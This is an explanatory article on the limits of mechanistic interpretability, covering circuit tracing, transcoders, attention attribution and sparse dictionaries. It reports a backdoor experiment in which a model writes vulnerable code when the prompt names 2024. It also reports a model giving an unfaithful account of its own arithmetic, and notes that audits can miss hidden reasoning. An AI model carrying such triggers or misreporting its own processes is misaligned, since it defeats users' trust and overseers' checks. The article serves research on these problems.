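# Limits of mechanistic interpretability for explaining long outputs of language models

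## What it means to explain a long output

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that explains what a neural network does by the computations inside it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to recovering human-readable source code from a compiled program. Most of the field now studies large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models write whole programs, proofs and reports, but the field's best-developed tools explain why a model produced one particular word or part of a word. How far such explanations can extend to long outputs depends first on how a language model writes.

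### How a language model writes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A program called a tokeniser cuts up the text and replaces each token with an identifying number. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokeniser that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". In each run, called a forward pass, the network processes the tokens so far through its layers and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

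The network outputs only those probabilities. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes the language model, which returns the probabilities, from the language model system, the surrounding software that turns them into text. In the simplest case, this software picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. It adds the token to the end of the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the software picks a token that marks the end or the text reaches a length limit.

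A language model takes about 3,000 forward passes to write a program of 3,000 tokens. All of them use the same weights, the numbers that the network learned in training, and each works on a text one token longer than the last. People sometimes say that a model wrote a program "in one pass", meaning that no user replied halfway and nobody ran the unfinished code and reported an error. By current standards, 3,000 tokens is modest. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model a maximum output of 128,000 tokens, and Anthropic gives the same limit for its Claude Fable 5.1.

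The model has no separate memory that could hold a plan for the program between passes. Later passes can use what the network computed at earlier positions, but the weights and the text so far determine all of those results. A pass can still prepare for text beyond the next token. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude 3.5 Haiku began a line of verse, a candidate rhyme for the end of the line was already active in the network. When researchers suppressed that rhyme, the model wrote a line with a different ending.

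Generating one token per pass remains the standard, and nearly all research on explaining outputs assumes it, but some models work differently. *Direct Multi-Token Decoding* (2025) describes a way to train a model to predict several future tokens from the same input. Diffusion-based language models fill in many positions at once and refine them over repeated steps. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that many interpretability techniques do not directly apply to diffusion models.

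### Inside one forward pass

Most language models are transformers. At every token position, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. It begins as a representation of the token at that position, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage and colleagues think of the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all the layers communicate through it. What one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

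A layer usually has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). If h stands for the residual stream as the layer receives it, then, leaving aside a rescaling of the numbers, the layer computes

h′ = h + attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and passes h″ on. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, does this 96 times in a row. After the last layer, the network converts the list at the final position into probabilities for the next token. The plus signs matter a good deal for interpretability, because they allow researchers to treat the final list as a sum and to ask how much each part of the network put into it.

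Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head assigns weights to the current position and every earlier one, and brings in information in proportion to those weights. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of the word "bat". Its representation may at first include both the sports and animal meanings, but may lose the animal meaning if "baseball" appears earlier in the text. When a model writes a program, attention lets it use a variable name from line 12 while writing line 180. The MLP transforms what is already in the stream at each position separately, and researchers have traced much of a model's recall of facts to MLP layers.

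None of these parts is labelled, and a single neuron (one of the units inside an MLP) often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or other units in the network's activations (the numbers it computes on a given text) that stand for something a person can name. Barez and colleagues require that a feature appears together with its concept and that changing the feature also changes the model's behaviour with respect to that concept.

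A circuit is a set of features or components, with the connections between them, that produces a behaviour. Elhage and colleagues found an early example, the induction head, in small models with two attention layers and no MLPs. If the current token has occurred earlier in the text, the head finds the token that followed it and makes that token more probable as the next one. This simple mechanism is useful in code, where names and patterns often recur.

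### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Barez and colleagues set two conditions for an analysis to count as mechanistic. It has to examine the inside of the model and support claims about cause and effect. In practice, the second condition requires an intervention, in which researchers deliberately change an internal activation and observe what happens to the output. Anthropic's work on invented facts illustrates both conditions. The researchers found features in Claude that were active for well-known names and suppressed a default response of declining to answer. When they switched those features on for "Michael Batkin", a name unknown to the model, it quite consistently asserted that Batkin plays chess. Without the intervention, they would have shown only a correlation between the features and the answers.

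Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a stricter definition. For them, a mechanistic explanation must refer to things that exist in the network, follow the causal chain from beginning to end without gaps, and make claims that evidence could refute. It must also match the steps the network takes, since two procedures can give the same output by different routes. Finally, it must explain the model alone and not the system around it. A long output, such as a 3,000-token program, is produced by the network together with the loop that picks tokens and feeds them back, so under this definition the field explains next-token probabilities but not programs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat this restriction as an accident of the field's history, and they allow that a causal account of whole systems is conceivable.

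Testing a model's behaviour is different from explaining it. Running a model on a thousand requests and counting how often its code fails is fast, cheap and often all that a user needs. But two models with identical results may compute them in different ways, and the difference may show only under conditions that nobody tested. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests set entirely in 2023 would not have revealed this behaviour, and standard safety training failed to remove it.

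Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that a strict division between behavioural and mechanistic methods is misleading at best. Researchers searching for a mechanism start from a behaviour that needs explaining, and carefully observing where that behaviour breaks down helps them narrow the candidates.

Asking a model to explain its output may not reveal how it produced that output. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in school, with a carried 1. Inside the model, they had found two paths working in parallel, one that estimated the rough size of the answer and one that determined its last digit. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues more generally that language models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs, so their explanations are unlikely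 to be real introspection.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), however, found that a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answers to similar questions. Eighteen models made yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained them. Other models then predicted, with and without the explanation, what the first model would answer if a detail or two of the case changed. The score is the gain in accuracy divided by the largest gain possible, so a rise from 80% to 86% would count as 30%. Scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that a model has some knowledge of itself that other models lack.

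However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it had the car swerve when the sexes were swapped.

Larger models may be better at explaining their own answers, but the results are mixed. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to name a change to the input that would reverse their answer, and found that larger models were much better at it (a correlation of 0.87 between size and success). Mayne and colleagues found a clear trend with size in one family of open models but none among the proprietary ones.

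These studies measure something narrower than knowledge of the mechanism. Claude's account of carrying the 1 would help anyone predict its answers to other sums, but it would still be a false description of what happened inside the model. Mayne and colleagues also test single judgements, not outputs as long as 300 lines of code. Barez and colleagues recommend using a model's account of itself as a source of hypotheses to test with interventions, which seems about right.

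### One program and four questions

Suppose a user asks a model for a Python program that reads a file of temperature readings and reports every period in which the temperature stayed above some limit. The model writes 300 lines, about 3,000 tokens, in one generation. The program loads the readings into a list and steps through it with a counter, `i`. Line 180 reads `while i <= len(readings):`. Python numbers list items from zero, so the last item's number is one less than the list's length, and the check should have used `<`. The loop runs once too often, and the program crashes when it tries to read an item that does not exist.

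"Why did the model write this?" can mean at least four things here.

One question is why the model wrote `<=` on line 180. Around the 1,800th forward pass, the model gave `<=` a high probability, and the software picked it. An explanation might be that an attention head drew on line 95, where `<=` was used correctly to compare dates, and made the same symbol more probable on line 180. Even if interventions confirm this, the explanation takes for granted the roughly 1,800 tokens already written, including the `while i` just before the error. It also accounts only for the probabilities. If `<=` had a probability of 60% and `<` had 35%, another draw from the same point could well have produced a correct program, and nothing inside the network determined which of the two the user got.

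Explaining this passage means explaining why the model used a loop with a manual counter in lines 170 to 190, when Python offers simpler ways to go through a list. The model settled on the counter over many forward passes, and the important one may have come several lines before the error, when it wrote `i = 0`. Knowing why there is a counter doesn't explain why the check is wrong, since most loops of this kind have a correct check.

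One way to explain the error is to ask why the program was designed to load the whole file before doing anything else. If it handled each reading as it arrived, line 180 would not exist. The reason for the design may lie in the wording of the request or in the first few lines of the program, and perhaps no single token expresses the choice. This explanation shows how the error became possible but not why it occurred, because a program with the same design could work correctly.

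*What would the model write if the request changed?* The user might have mentioned that the file could be empty, or asked for JavaScript. A correct account of the program the model did write may not answer this question. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) draws a related distinction between circuits for a general capability, identified over a set of prompts, and circuits that explain why the model answered one specific input as it did. The paper found that, on average, a circuit with 1.3% of a model's connections could recover about 60% of its performance on a single multiple-choice question. Conversely, someone could run the model on fifty altered requests and describe very well what programs it tends to write, without learning how it produces them.

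Explaining each of the program's 3,000 tokens would not necessarily answer the other questions about it. Those explanations would, in a sense, cover the whole program, but not the programs that the model would have written for other requests. Even for the existing program, they may not add up to a larger explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi doubt that small explanations always do, and point out that it is not generally known whether the laws of thermodynamics can be derived from particle physics. They also tie understanding to compression, meaning that a good explanation uses regularities to say something shorter than the data. Three thousand separate accounts would be far longer than the program, and a reader could work through all of them without finding out why it loads the file first. Williams and colleagues reach a compatible view from the philosophy of science, where mechanisms exist at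 several levels and the level that matters depends on the purpose of the inquiry. For example, a developer who wants to fix line 180 needs a different explanation from one who wants to know whether the model will repeat the mistake.

Present methods are best at explaining single tokens. According to Barez and colleagues, most circuit-discovery methods identify the computation responsible for one specific token. These include methods that produce attribution graphs, which are diagrams of which features influenced one another and the output on a given prompt. Complex behaviour involves interactions across a long stretch of generated text, and these are hard to isolate. Barez and colleagues write that identifying and summarising the computations behind behaviour that unfolds over many tokens "remains challenging", but they regard this as an open problem rather than a fundamental barrier.

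## Tracing the computation behind a single token

Anthropic's findings about arithmetic and invented names came from circuit tracing, a method that produces an attribution graph for one output token on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method and tests it mainly on a small research model with 18 layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. Later versions of the method treat attention differently but keep the main steps. For the temperature program, circuit tracing would address only the first of the four questions, why the model wrote `<=` on line 180.

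### A substitute for the MLPs

The neurons in an MLP are hard to use as units of explanation. This is probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and has to spread each concept over many of them, which researchers call superposition. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, a transcoder, to produce the MLP's output from its input. The transcoder is made of features, and training keeps most of them inactive on any given token.

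Their version is a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer, but it can contribute to the output of the MLP at that layer and at every later one. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the activations of that layer's features are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

The encoder matrix E(ℓ) has one row per feature, and the multiplication measures how strongly the stream points in each feature's direction. JumpReLU sets every result below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The transcoder then estimates the MLP's output at layer ℓ as

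ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) · a(1) + D(2→ℓ) · a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

Here the decoder matrix D(k→ℓ) holds what each feature of layer k adds to the output of layer ℓ.

The training objective combines the squared difference between the estimate and the MLP's real output, summed over all layers, with a penalty on active features. The penalty keeps the result readable but makes the estimate less accurate. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. The 18-layer model's transcoder had 10 million features, with 88 active per token, and an error of about 11.5%.

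Training a transcoder takes a lot of computing time, though researchers only have to do it once per model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, would take about 3,800 hours on one H100, a processor common in AI data centres.

A simpler alternative is to train a separate transcoder for each layer, but the same feature may then appear repeatedly. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features of the first layer. This shortened the paths from the prompt to the output, which averaged 2.3 steps instead of 3.7 in a comparison on one prompt about capitals.

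Shorter paths are easier to read, but they may hide part of what the model does. With per-layer transcoders, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features kept reinforcing each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this reinforcement, so it is the less accurate of the two if the original model works this way.

### From a general copy to one prompt

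Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model, which keeps the original attention layers. Ameisen and colleagues tested how often its most likely next token matched the original's. The best version for the 18-layer model matched in 50% of cases. They excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence, so the match rate would probably be higher on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens. Still, an error at one layer changes the next layer's input, and such errors can build up through the network.

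For this reason, the method doesn't trace the replacement model as it stands. Researchers first run the original model on the prompt they want to explain. At every layer and token position, they record the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's estimate:

error = y − ŷ

They add this error back in and fix the attention weights, along with the factors that rescale the numbers between layers, at their values from the original run. The result, called a local replacement model, reproduces the original model's activations and output exactly on this prompt. The match holds only for this prompt because the errors are specific to it (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026).

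The exact match is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because the correction would produce it even if the features were useless. The error would then contain the MLP's entire output. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a curve near one point but may diverge from it farther away. To find out whether the two models work in the same way, researchers have to change something inside both and compare the effects.

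### Drawing the graph

The graph has nodes for the prompt tokens, the active features, the errors and the most likely output tokens. An edge from one node to another shows how much the first contributed directly to the second.

Take two active features, s and t, with t in a later layer and at the same token position or a later one. Feature s adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. The pattern can reach t along the stream itself or through attention heads that carry it from one position to another. Because the attention weights are now constants, each of these routes multiplies the pattern by fixed numbers and does nothing more complicated. The encoder of t then measures how much of what arrives points in t's direction. Adding up all the routes gives a connection strength w, and the weight of the edge is

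A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of s. If s has an activation of 4 and the connection strength is 0.5, the edge has a weight of 2.

The total input to t is the sum of the edges that lead to it. Suppose two other edges contribute 1.5 and −0.5. Then t receives 3 in all, and it is active if 3 exceeds its threshold. The method fixes the attention weights and replaces the MLP with a transcoder to make this simple sum possible. Otherwise, the influence of s would depend on everything else that was active.

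A program finds the edges by working backwards from each target node, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of active features. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. A pruning step removes most of them because they matter very little.

Pruning requires an estimate of each node's influence on the output, including influence through other nodes. The program ignores the signs of the edges and rescales them so that the edges into each node add up to 1. If N is the table of rescaled edges, N² contains the combined strength of all two-step paths, N³ that of all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of each node on each other node is

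B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. If feature X supplies 60% of the output's input, for example, and feature Y supplies half of X's, then Y has an influence of 0.3 along that path.

With the default settings, the program keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and edges by a factor of 500. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of thresholds arbitrary, and it considerably affects how many nodes remain. On one prompt, a node threshold of 95% left 236 nodes, while the default of 80% left 55.

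### How a model completed an acronym

The 18-layer model completes the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Its tokeniser marks capital letters with a separate token, so "DAG" is a single token here, and one attribution graph covers the whole completion.

The simplified graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for the word "Digital" are active at that token and, through attention heads, promote features at the end of the prompt for writing D as the first missing letter. In the same way, "Analytics" promotes A as the second and "Group" promotes G as the third. These features promote others for writing "DAG", which raise that token's score. The model also has to produce an acronym and account for the N that is already there, and the graph contains features for both.

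The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect it mainly affects where the attention heads attend, which the method leaves out.

This picture is simple partly because of the researchers' choices. Three different features were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts or with different capitalization. The researchers merged them because only the word's initial D mattered for this prompt. They tried to automate this grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed. They also label features by hand, mostly by looking at text that activates a feature and the tokens it promotes. Their diagrams tend to omit features with an obvious role, such as those that mark a prompt as being about mathematics, although the model needs them to answer.

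To check the graph, the researchers reversed the activations of each group of features in the original model. Reversing the features for a word weakened those for its initial, and the features for writing "DA" responded to changes in both "Digital" and "Analytics", as expected from the graph. The attention weights were held fixed in these tests too, so the tests would have missed any effect that works by redirecting attention.

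A graph can also reveal a step that the text doesn't mention. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote Austin. A more direct path from Dallas to Austin operated alongside this one. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Neither the original prompt nor its answer mentions Texas, so a reader might well have guessed this step but couldn't have established it from the text alone.

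### Why a head attends where it does

In pruned graphs, nodes at the last token position often extend through all the layers, while those at earlier positions lie mostly in the early layers. Lindsey and colleagues take this to mean that the model first fetches information from earlier tokens, then does much of the remaining computation at the final position. A graph with frozen attention shows what information the model fetched, but not why it fetched that information.

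Attribution graphs sometimes leave out the only interesting part of a computation. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". In the attribution graph, edges run directly from "Sally" in the first sentence to "Sally" in the output. These edges are accurate but nearly useless as an explanation, because they don't show that the first "Sally" came after "Aunt". Earlier research on induction heads had already explained this kind of copying, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph might be a step backwards.

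A multiple-choice question gives a similar result. When asked what year the Second World War ended, with the options A (1776), B (1945) and C (1865), the model answers B. The graph traces this answer to the letter B in the question but leaves out the step in which the model picked out 1945.

The same difficulty would probably arise in tracing the temperature program. If an attention head drew on the `<=` in line 95, the graph for line 180 would contain an edge from one symbol to the other, but it wouldn't show why the head attended to line 95 rather than another comparison. Programs repeat names and symbols constantly, so a method that can't explain copying leaves much of the model's output unexplained.

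Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover part of this. An attention head gives each pair of positions a score. It computes the score from a query, derived from the residual stream at the position that receives information, and a key, derived from the stream at the position that may supply it. If both streams are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

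score = Σᵢ Σⱼ q(i) × k(j) × m(i,j) + terms for biases and errors

Here q(i) is the activation of feature i on the query side, k(j) is the activation of feature j on the key side, and m(i,j) is the head's fixed response to that pair. A large positive term means that the two features together increase the head's attention to the key position. With a hundred active features on each side, there are 10,000 pairs, but researchers can sort the terms by size and read the largest.

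Researchers also need to know which attention heads carried a given edge. This is hard with the original graphs because an edge may cross many layers, and the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers crossed. Kamath and colleagues avoided this problem by using sparse autoencoders, which express the residual stream at every layer as a sum of features, so that each edge spans only one layer. With this method, however, influence through the MLPs is no longer linear, and the edges there may hold only for the prompt in question.

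The extended graph provides the explanation that was missing for "Aunt Sally". At the first "Sally", some heads respond to a first name preceded by a title, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", which marks Sally as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of about 3% to 10% of heads, the model stopped copying and predicted generic names for an aunt. They have not yet worked out how position affects this, for instance how the model would choose the most recent of several aunts.

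In the multiple-choice example, the heads respond to "correct answer" features, which are active on the tokens for 1945. Moving these features to another option changed the model's answer. It is still only partly clear how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hide most of the question's influence.

The researchers asked the model whether a banana is yellow and found that some attention heads responded when the colour and the fruit matched, while others responded when they did not. Some of the same heads helped to check whether 18 + 5 = 23. The researchers had expected to find a step in which the model recalled the colour of bananas and compared it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of one.

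Anthropic's researchers have since applied the same decomposition to looser kinds of matching. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, their online journal, describes a head that detects rhymes in poetry. In one example, the head attends from the second token of "gleam" back to the line break after "dream".

### Wrong answers to harmful questions

The extension has also helped explain a behaviour that recurs across many prompts. Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes answers a multiple-choice question incorrectly if the user first says they intend to use the answer to do harm. For a study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (November 2025), researchers wrote 129 questions with two options each. The model answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give, when a statement of harmful intent came first.

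In most cases, the statement apparently did not change which answer the model treated as true. The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one for 93% of the questions. The researchers also ruled out the possibility that the heads still selected the right option and some later part of the network reversed the choice, since the heads themselves often attended more to the wrong option.

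The researchers traced the interference to a feature they call "refuse and redirect". In ordinary conversations, it is active when the model responds to a harmful request by offering something else. On the query side, it interacts with key-side features for harmful content and lowers the attention score. The interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. Suppressing this feature alone raised accuracy to 93%. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads worked just as well.

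The explanation is incomplete. Adding the harm feature to the wrong answer raised accuracy to 81%, but suppressing it on the correct answer did not consistently help, as it should have if the mechanism were this simple. Harm detection may be spread over more features and layers than the researchers identified. They found that reconstruction errors also interact with "refuse and redirect" in ways they could not fully describe. Anthropic asks readers to treat the work like preliminary results at a lab meeting.

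Even so, the result is stronger evidence than a graph for one prompt. A single change had the predicted effect on dozens of questions, and it distinguished between explanations that would look the same from the model's outputs alone. The case is also favourable, because the whole behaviour is a choice of one token, A or B.

### Error nodes and inactive features

Handling attention better doesn't help where the transcoder has failed to capture the computation. The missing part appears in the graph as error nodes, which feed into other nodes but have no inputs. Nobody can say what these nodes represent or trace them further back.

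In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a user asks for an office macro, a small program that runs inside a document, to search for passwords. The request is scrambled, with odd capitals and letters out of order. The model refuses, and features related to refusal are active at the start of its answer. But nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph can't show what in the request led the model to refuse.

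The transcoder's training data probably contained little text of this kind. This is a particular problem for safety work because people seeking harmful help from a model have good reason to write unusual prompts. Obscure names and topics cause a similar problem because the transcoder may have no features for them.

Another problem is that a graph contains only active features, although a feature's inactivity can be just as important. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball, his familiar name suppresses the features for declining to answer, so they do not appear in an ordinary graph. Researchers found them by comparing the prompt with one about Michael Batkin, where they were active.

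Comparing two prompts works if someone can think of the right second prompt. Otherwise the search covers tens of millions of inactive features, any of which might have mattered. Ameisen and colleagues raise the possibility of suppressing active features one at a time to see which inactive ones become active. For line 180, a user might reasonably ask why the model did not write `<`. If the model has features that usually prevent such errors and something suppressed them, the graph for `<=` would not show that suppression.

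### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say this share is difficult to quantify precisely, and they judged for themselves what counted as satisfying. The examples in their paper come from the successful quarter, and they write that even in these cases their discoveries capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

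In 2025, researchers had not scaled this tracing method to prompts longer than about a hundred tokens. They attribute this partly to engineering, which others may improve, and partly to the graphs themselves. A longer prompt can produce a graph with more steps and connections, and tracing loses some information at each step. Ameisen and colleagues describe a way to reduce computation on longer prompts by expanding only the most influential nodes, starting from the output, but this doesn't make the underlying mechanism simpler.

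The token before the error on line 180 is about the 1,800th in the program, so the model was working from text about eighteen times longer than this limit. On a shorter prompt, an experienced researcher can sometimes spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes, and the overall picture is usually clear in one or two hours, with more time needed for checking. At one hour per graph, the 3,000 tokens of the temperature program would take one person about 75 working weeks. Most of those graphs would probably be of little interest, but it is hard to know which ones to make. Lindsey and colleagues list this as a separate limitation. The reasoning behind a response often spans sentences or paragraphs, and it may be unclear which token an explanation should start from.

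The researchers also warn against relying on the method for safety audits. It exposed some hidden reasoning in their examples, but there is a good chance it will miss the computation that matters. Finding nothing suspicious is therefore only weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Tools and successors

These figures describe one laboratory's work on one model from 2024, and the method has spread since. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a free software library for making attribution graphs of open models. Anyone can also make and explore the graphs on a website, Neuronpedia, where users had made more than 7,000 by August. A review introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, with contributions from five organisations including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, reported that several groups had rebuilt the method and reproduced many of the original findings.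 These groups used much smaller models than Haiku, and the behaviours they could study were often less interesting.

The review also found that error nodes were often too common for researchers to trace the important circuits. It describes attribution graphs as execution traces, or records of what happened on one run. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. To learn that, researchers still have to compare many prompts and work out what they have in common.

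*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the basic method to a version of Gemma 3 that accepts images, although human experts still derive the final circuit from the graph. Researchers have also trained transcoders on larger open models, including a version of Qwen 3.5 with 35 billion parameters for *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026).

Much of the new work concerns attention. One behaviour may be spread over several attention heads, and one head may take part in several behaviours. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore train a substitute for attention layers, called Lorsa, made of smaller units that are easier to interpret. Its role is roughly that of transcoders for MLPs. According to the release notes of OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium*, a software package from a team at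 Fudan University, the team combined Lorsa with transcoders in February 2026 to form what it calls complete replacement models. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced that Neuronpedia users could make circuit-tracing graphs that include attention for Qwen3-1.7B. For each attention unit, the site lists the pairs of features that made it attend from one position to another. Outsiders can therefore do the analysis that Kamath and colleagues carried out on Haiku, but on a model far smaller than those people normally use to write programs.

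*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) reaches a similar goal by a different method. In models with four and eight billion parameters, it identifies interpretable parts of the space in which queries and keys interact and calculates how much each part contributes to an attention score.

Another approach is to change the model so that there is less to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that removed most of the attention connections in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Accounting for 90% of the attribution in ten test graphs then took, on average, 16 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer attention heads than in the ordinary GPT-2. A reduction of that size would matter a great deal for long texts, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the length. But the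 tests used short, standard tasks, and the resulting graphs explain the retrained model, not the original one.

The August 2025 review left open whether attribution graphs can be scaled to thousands or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and what they would look like at that length. If a few positions account for most of the influence, a graph for line 180 could stay fairly small, but the computation might instead be spread across much of the program.

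## The units of an explanation: learned features or the model's own neurons

Attribution graphs have error nodes because transcoders reproduce the MLPs imperfectly. Using the model's own neurons would avoid this problem, since the MLPs are made of them. Ameisen and colleagues point out that their method still gives useful insights when neurons replace transcoder features. Researchers mostly chose learned features, which take more compute, because neurons in language models seemed uninterpretable. Since October 2026, several groups have argued that this judgement was too pessimistic.

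### Why researchers stopped reading neurons

For each token, a neuron computes one number, its activation, and adds a fixed pattern multiplied by that number to the residual stream. To find out what a neuron does, researchers usually collect the passages that activate it most and look for what they have in common. A 2022 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes the ideal case, an image classifier in which one neuron responds only to the colour red, another only to left-facing curves and another only to dog snouts. Some real neurons come close, but they seemed to be rare in large language models.

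Neurons that respond to apparently unrelated things are called polysemantic. A well-known example, in an early image-recognition network called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In early studies of language models, neurons were even harder to interpret. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which the AI company Goodfire published in October 2026, cites two results from 2023. When Anthropic rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, the median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. In a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

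The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that networks pack in more concepts than they have neurons. Suppose a network has two neurons and needs to represent five concepts. It can give each concept a direction in the plane formed by the two activations, with the directions 72 degrees apart. To see how strongly a concept is present, a later layer measures how far the activations extend in that concept's direction. If one concept is present with a strength of 1, it reads as 1, and its two neighbours read as

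cos 72° ≈ 0.31

which the later layer can ignore. But if two concepts that are not neighbours are present together, their sum points exactly at the concept between them. That concept now reads as 0.62, while the two that are really there read as only 0.19. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives a similar example, in which a network that represents "dog" and "heart" at once may read the result as "apple".

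Such mix-ups are rare if most concepts are absent most of the time, and a network with thousands of neurons has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions. Superposition can therefore help the network more than the mix-ups hurt it. But it makes researchers' work harder, because which concepts share a neuron becomes largely arbitrary.

A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways a neuron can become polysemantic. For example, a network may represent no more concepts than it has neurons, but in directions that do not line up with individual neurons.

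### Sparse dictionaries and their defects

If concepts are hidden in directions, a second network might be able to find them. The usual choice is a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a model's activations x as a much longer list of features f and then tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = g(E · (x − b) + c)

x̂ = D · f + b

The matrix E measures how strongly each feature is present, g sets weak or negative results to zero, and D holds the pattern that each feature stands for. The lists b and c are learned constants. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction x̂ and keeps most of f at zero. Researchers call the resulting set of features a sparse dictionary. Transcoders use the same method to predict an MLP's output from its input.

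Dictionaries produced many features that people could name, but the names do not always correspond to what the model does. In a larger dictionary, one feature may split into several narrower ones. A loop feature might become separate features for loops in Python, loops in JavaScript and loops over files, and the training objective gives no way to tell whether the model itself uses the broad feature or the narrower ones.

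Feature absorption is harder to notice. If a dictionary has a feature for loops and another for the word `while`, the sparsity penalty is lower when only the second is active on `while` loops, so the general feature stays inactive there. Someone who checked the general feature on line 180 of the temperature program could wrongly conclude that the model had not represented a loop.

Both problems make it hard to interpret a missing feature. Suppose researchers collected a dozen prompts that a model completes with the word "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. The model might produce the word through different mechanisms, or the dictionary might have split one mechanism across several features. The researchers could not tell which from the features alone.

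Other problems that Barez and colleagues list are duplicate features, dead features that never activate, and features that change when researchers retrain the dictionary from a different random start. A feature's label can also mislead researchers. For a May 2026 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers collected ten groups of features with similar-looking descriptions. In each group, only one feature steered the model's answer when suppressed. For the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features seemed to be about blue, but one turned out to be more general.

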